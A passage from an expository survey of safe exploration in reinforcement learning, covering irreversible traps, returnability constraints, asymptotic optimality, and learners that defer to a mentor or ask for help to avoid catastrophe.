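A learner that knows nothing about p can't guarantee a good result by being cautious either. If it never tries the policy, it may lose 0.3 per period, and if it tries at once, it may lose 0.6. The best compromise is to try with probability 1/3, which gives an expected loss of 0.2 per period whether the policy is good or a trap. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of periods, whatever the learner does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025)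 calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that traps rule out low regret even when the learner has a finite list of possible environments. Any method that handles traps needs something extra, such as knowledge about the environment or someone to ask.

### Safety as the ability to return

Amodei and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that methods like R-max, which assume the maximum reward for anything unfamiliar, make no attempt to avoid danger. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had already proposed a remedy that works with R-max and most other methods based on exploration bonuses. They let the learner explore only if it will probably be able to get back. Their test for a policy has four steps:

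1. The robot leaves home and follows the exploring policy.
2. At a random moment, the operator recalls it.
3. The robot switches to a return policy, which must be the same for every map it considers possible.
4. The exploring policy passes if the chance of getting home, averaged over those maps, is at least a chosen safety level, such as 98%.

The third step matters because a route home may exist even when the robot lacks the information to find it. If the exit is on the left in half of the possible maps and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn can't be undone, the robot has only an even chance of reaching the exit.

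Planning with an average of the possible maps is also unsafe. Suppose a door is either always unlocked or always locked, with equal probability. On the averaged map, each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually, but its real chance of getting home is only 50%.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the exact test is NP-hard by turning 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a robot's route home. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each with three alternatives such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the goal is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. We can picture each condition as a wall with three doors, and a door opens only if its alternative holds. The robot must pass every wall to get home, and it treats all assignments as equally likely. It has some chance of getting home only if at least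 one assignment satisfies every condition, so a fast test for safe policies would also solve the puzzle.

Moldovan and Abbeel's practical method uses the averaged map but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. If a move either always works or always fails, and the robot believes with probability q that it works, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) per attempt. With q at 0.8, an attempt adds 0.80 − 0.32 = 0.48 to the calculated chance of return. On the averaged map, the robot can try again in the 20% of cases where it fails, so the total is 0.48/0.8, or 60%. The real chance is 80%. In this case the method calculates a 40% risk of getting stuck, twice the real risk of 20%. They prove that the method never understates this risk, given the robot's beliefs.

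After each move, the robot solves an ordinary planning problem to find the best return policy under these penalties. It then uses a linear programme to find the most informative exploration policy that meets the safety level.

In their grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the squares next to it. A version of R-max adapted to this task got stuck before it had seen the whole map. The safe explorer delayed one drop until it had seen enough of the map to establish that there was a way back. On randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the share of the map that the robot explored, because a robot that gets stuck can't explore any further.

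A second experiment simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a real map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Information in the table is the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

| Safety level | Information gained about the terrain | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
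| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover promptly got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the averaged map and no penalties did just as badly, even with a safety level of 98%.

A level of 98% covers only one plan, because the published algorithm defines "home" as the robot's position when it replans. Small risks can therefore add up over thousands of steps. The calculation also relies on the robot's beliefs about unseen terrain. Finally, a robot that injures someone can still drive home, so returnability has to supplement a limit on harm.

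*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes later work. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) also used Bayesian inference for safe exploration. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility from the order of events in sample runs. If one state always comes before another, as an intact shelf comes before a broken one, the learner infers that it can't return to the first state from the second. Neither method has a regret bound. The second method also needs sample runs that contain irreversible events, and someone has to produce these safely.

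### What "optimal" means in a trap

Another line of research keeps optimism and sets a different standard of success. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually does as well as possible from the situation it is in. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, proved that an optimistic agent meets this standard if the true environment is on a finite list of deterministic ones. The agent repeats three steps:

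1. Among the environments that fit its history, choose the one that allows the highest future reward.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it.
3. Cross out every environment that the history contradicts.

Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the chosen environment predicts every reward correctly. The reward it predicts for the agent's policy is at least as high as any policy could earn in the true environment, because the true environment is still on the list and the agent chose the most favourable one. The agent receives the predicted reward, so its policy is optimal from that point, and the proof doesn't need ergodicity.

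Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of steps at which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below the best possible. For m environments and a discount factor γ (the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before), the limit is

$$\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

With ten environments, γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, that is about 460 steps. When outcomes are random, the agent rules out an environment once the history is much less probable under it than under the best-fitting environment. The agent then comes within any chosen ε of optimal, with a probability that depends on how strict this test is.

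The limit on errors doesn't take into account whether a mistake can be undone, as the choice between 0.6 and 0.9 shows. The agent's list has two environments, one in which the untried policy works and one in which it destroys the system. Because the agent is optimistic, it chooses the first and tries the policy. If this destroys the system, the agent removes the first environment from the list. Every policy now earns nothing, so anything the agent does from then on counts as optimal. The fatal step is counted as one error, the same as a step that loses slightly more than ε, even though the agent will earn 0.6 less in every later period than if it had never tried the policy.

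Plaut and colleagues (2025) criticise asymptotic optimality for this reason. They define regret by running the learner and a reference policy separately from the same starting point, so a learner in a trap keeps losing reward as long as the reference policy stays out of it.

### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with a much broader guarantee. These agents become asymptotically optimal in every *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate. The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either make it happen or lose access to it.

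An agent loses access to an event when, after some point, it no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities with at least some fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing most of its other abilities. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen can be dangerous.

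The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button ten times without benefit. Its experience is consistent with a computable environment in which the eleventh press brings maximum reward for ever. Under the No Heaven assumption, its present prospects are worse than that maximum, so to be optimal in that environment it has to press the button again. The same argument applies after the eleventh press, and to any sequence of actions in any kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one of those sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1% and approaches zero with further attempts.

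A second theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. Its guarantee is slightly weaker because the event may remain possible on increasingly rare occasions.

The theorems apply only to agents with this universal guarantee. Cohen and colleagues discuss three such agents, including a form of Thompson sampling, and the result holds for all three even without the No Heaven assumption. Sunehag and Hutter's agent and UCB1 both lack the guarantee. Sunehag and Hutter's agent tests only the environments on its list, so it has no reason to press the button again unless one of them rewards the eleventh press. UCB1's margin for an unused option keeps growing, so it would keep trying an option with a constant risk of destruction until the option destroyed it. The theorem doesn't give a time by which destruction or incapacitation must occur.

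An agent that gives up the universal guarantee can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward given its current beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to it never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another trial is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. If the action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what the universal guarantee leads to.

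### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, which can be a person or an existing program that people trust. At each step, Mentee either follows the policy it expects to earn the most or lets the mentor act. It has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's behavior, and it calculates how much it would learn from watching the mentor for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act.

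They prove that Mentee's chance of handing over control falls to zero and that in the long run its policy is at least as good as the mentor's, provided that rewards in the distant future count for little. This chance falls because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and each informative handover reduces it.

The experiment used a grid of 100 squares with reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and falling into a trap subtracted 30 from the reward at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the three agents with the universal guarantee. Those three agents all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The comparison favours Mentee because it was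 the only learner with access to the mentor.

The main objection is that Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor. If the mentor always uses the policy that earns 0.6, Mentee may never try the one that earns 0.9, even if that policy is safe. In the grid world, Mentee did better than a mentor that moved at random, which is a low standard. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe overall, because it can enter a trap by mistake while following its own policy.

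Kosoy's method can do better than its adviser. According to Cohen and colleagues, the learner acts alone only when it has already seen the adviser take the same action in the same state. If the adviser never takes a fatal action and takes the best action 5% of the time, the learner will eventually see the best action in the states it keeps visiting, and can then take it every time. But the regret bound requires a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states. A robot that steers by camera doesn't meet this condition.

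### How often the learner has to ask

Plaut and colleagues (2024) measure success by the chance of completing a run without a catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

A version of their construction shows how small risks add up. Suppose the robot faces a million situations, split evenly into 10,000 groups. In each group, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. The mentor knows which action is safe, but an answer about one group reveals nothing about the others. A robot that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 groups and gets about half of them wrong. It then takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout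 is about 0.001%.

The mentor's choices in this example follow no pattern. If they instead followed a rule simple enough to learn, such as braking whenever an obstacle is closer than a certain distance, the learner could predict many of them from a few answers. Plaut and colleagues show that in such cases a learner can keep both its added risk and its rate of questions close to zero in long runs. They also assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. The learner predicts what the mentor would do, then checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a similar enough situation. If so, it takes the action; otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also asks occasional questions at random to improve its predictions.

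The 2025 paper extends this approach to reward in MDPs with traps. If a learner can guarantee, in every problem of this kind, that its total added risk over T steps is at most R, then it earns at most (T + 1)R less than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to show that a learner can keep average regret close to zero over long runs in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Unlike Kosoy's result, theirs guarantees only the mentor's level of reward. Their learner never uses the rewards it receives, so it cannot discover that another action is better than the mentor's.

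The number of questions is the main practical obstacle. If n numbers describe each situation, regret and questions are both of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner asks the mentor in about 3% of a million steps when n is 1, 10% when n is 2 and 53% when n is 10. When n is 10, the rate falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the learner with records of the mentor's past decisions, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

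The method also requires the learner to measure exactly how similar two situations are, and the paper describes detecting unfamiliar situations as a major open problem. If a robot trained on dry floors classifies a wet floor as familiar, it won't ask for help before driving onto it.
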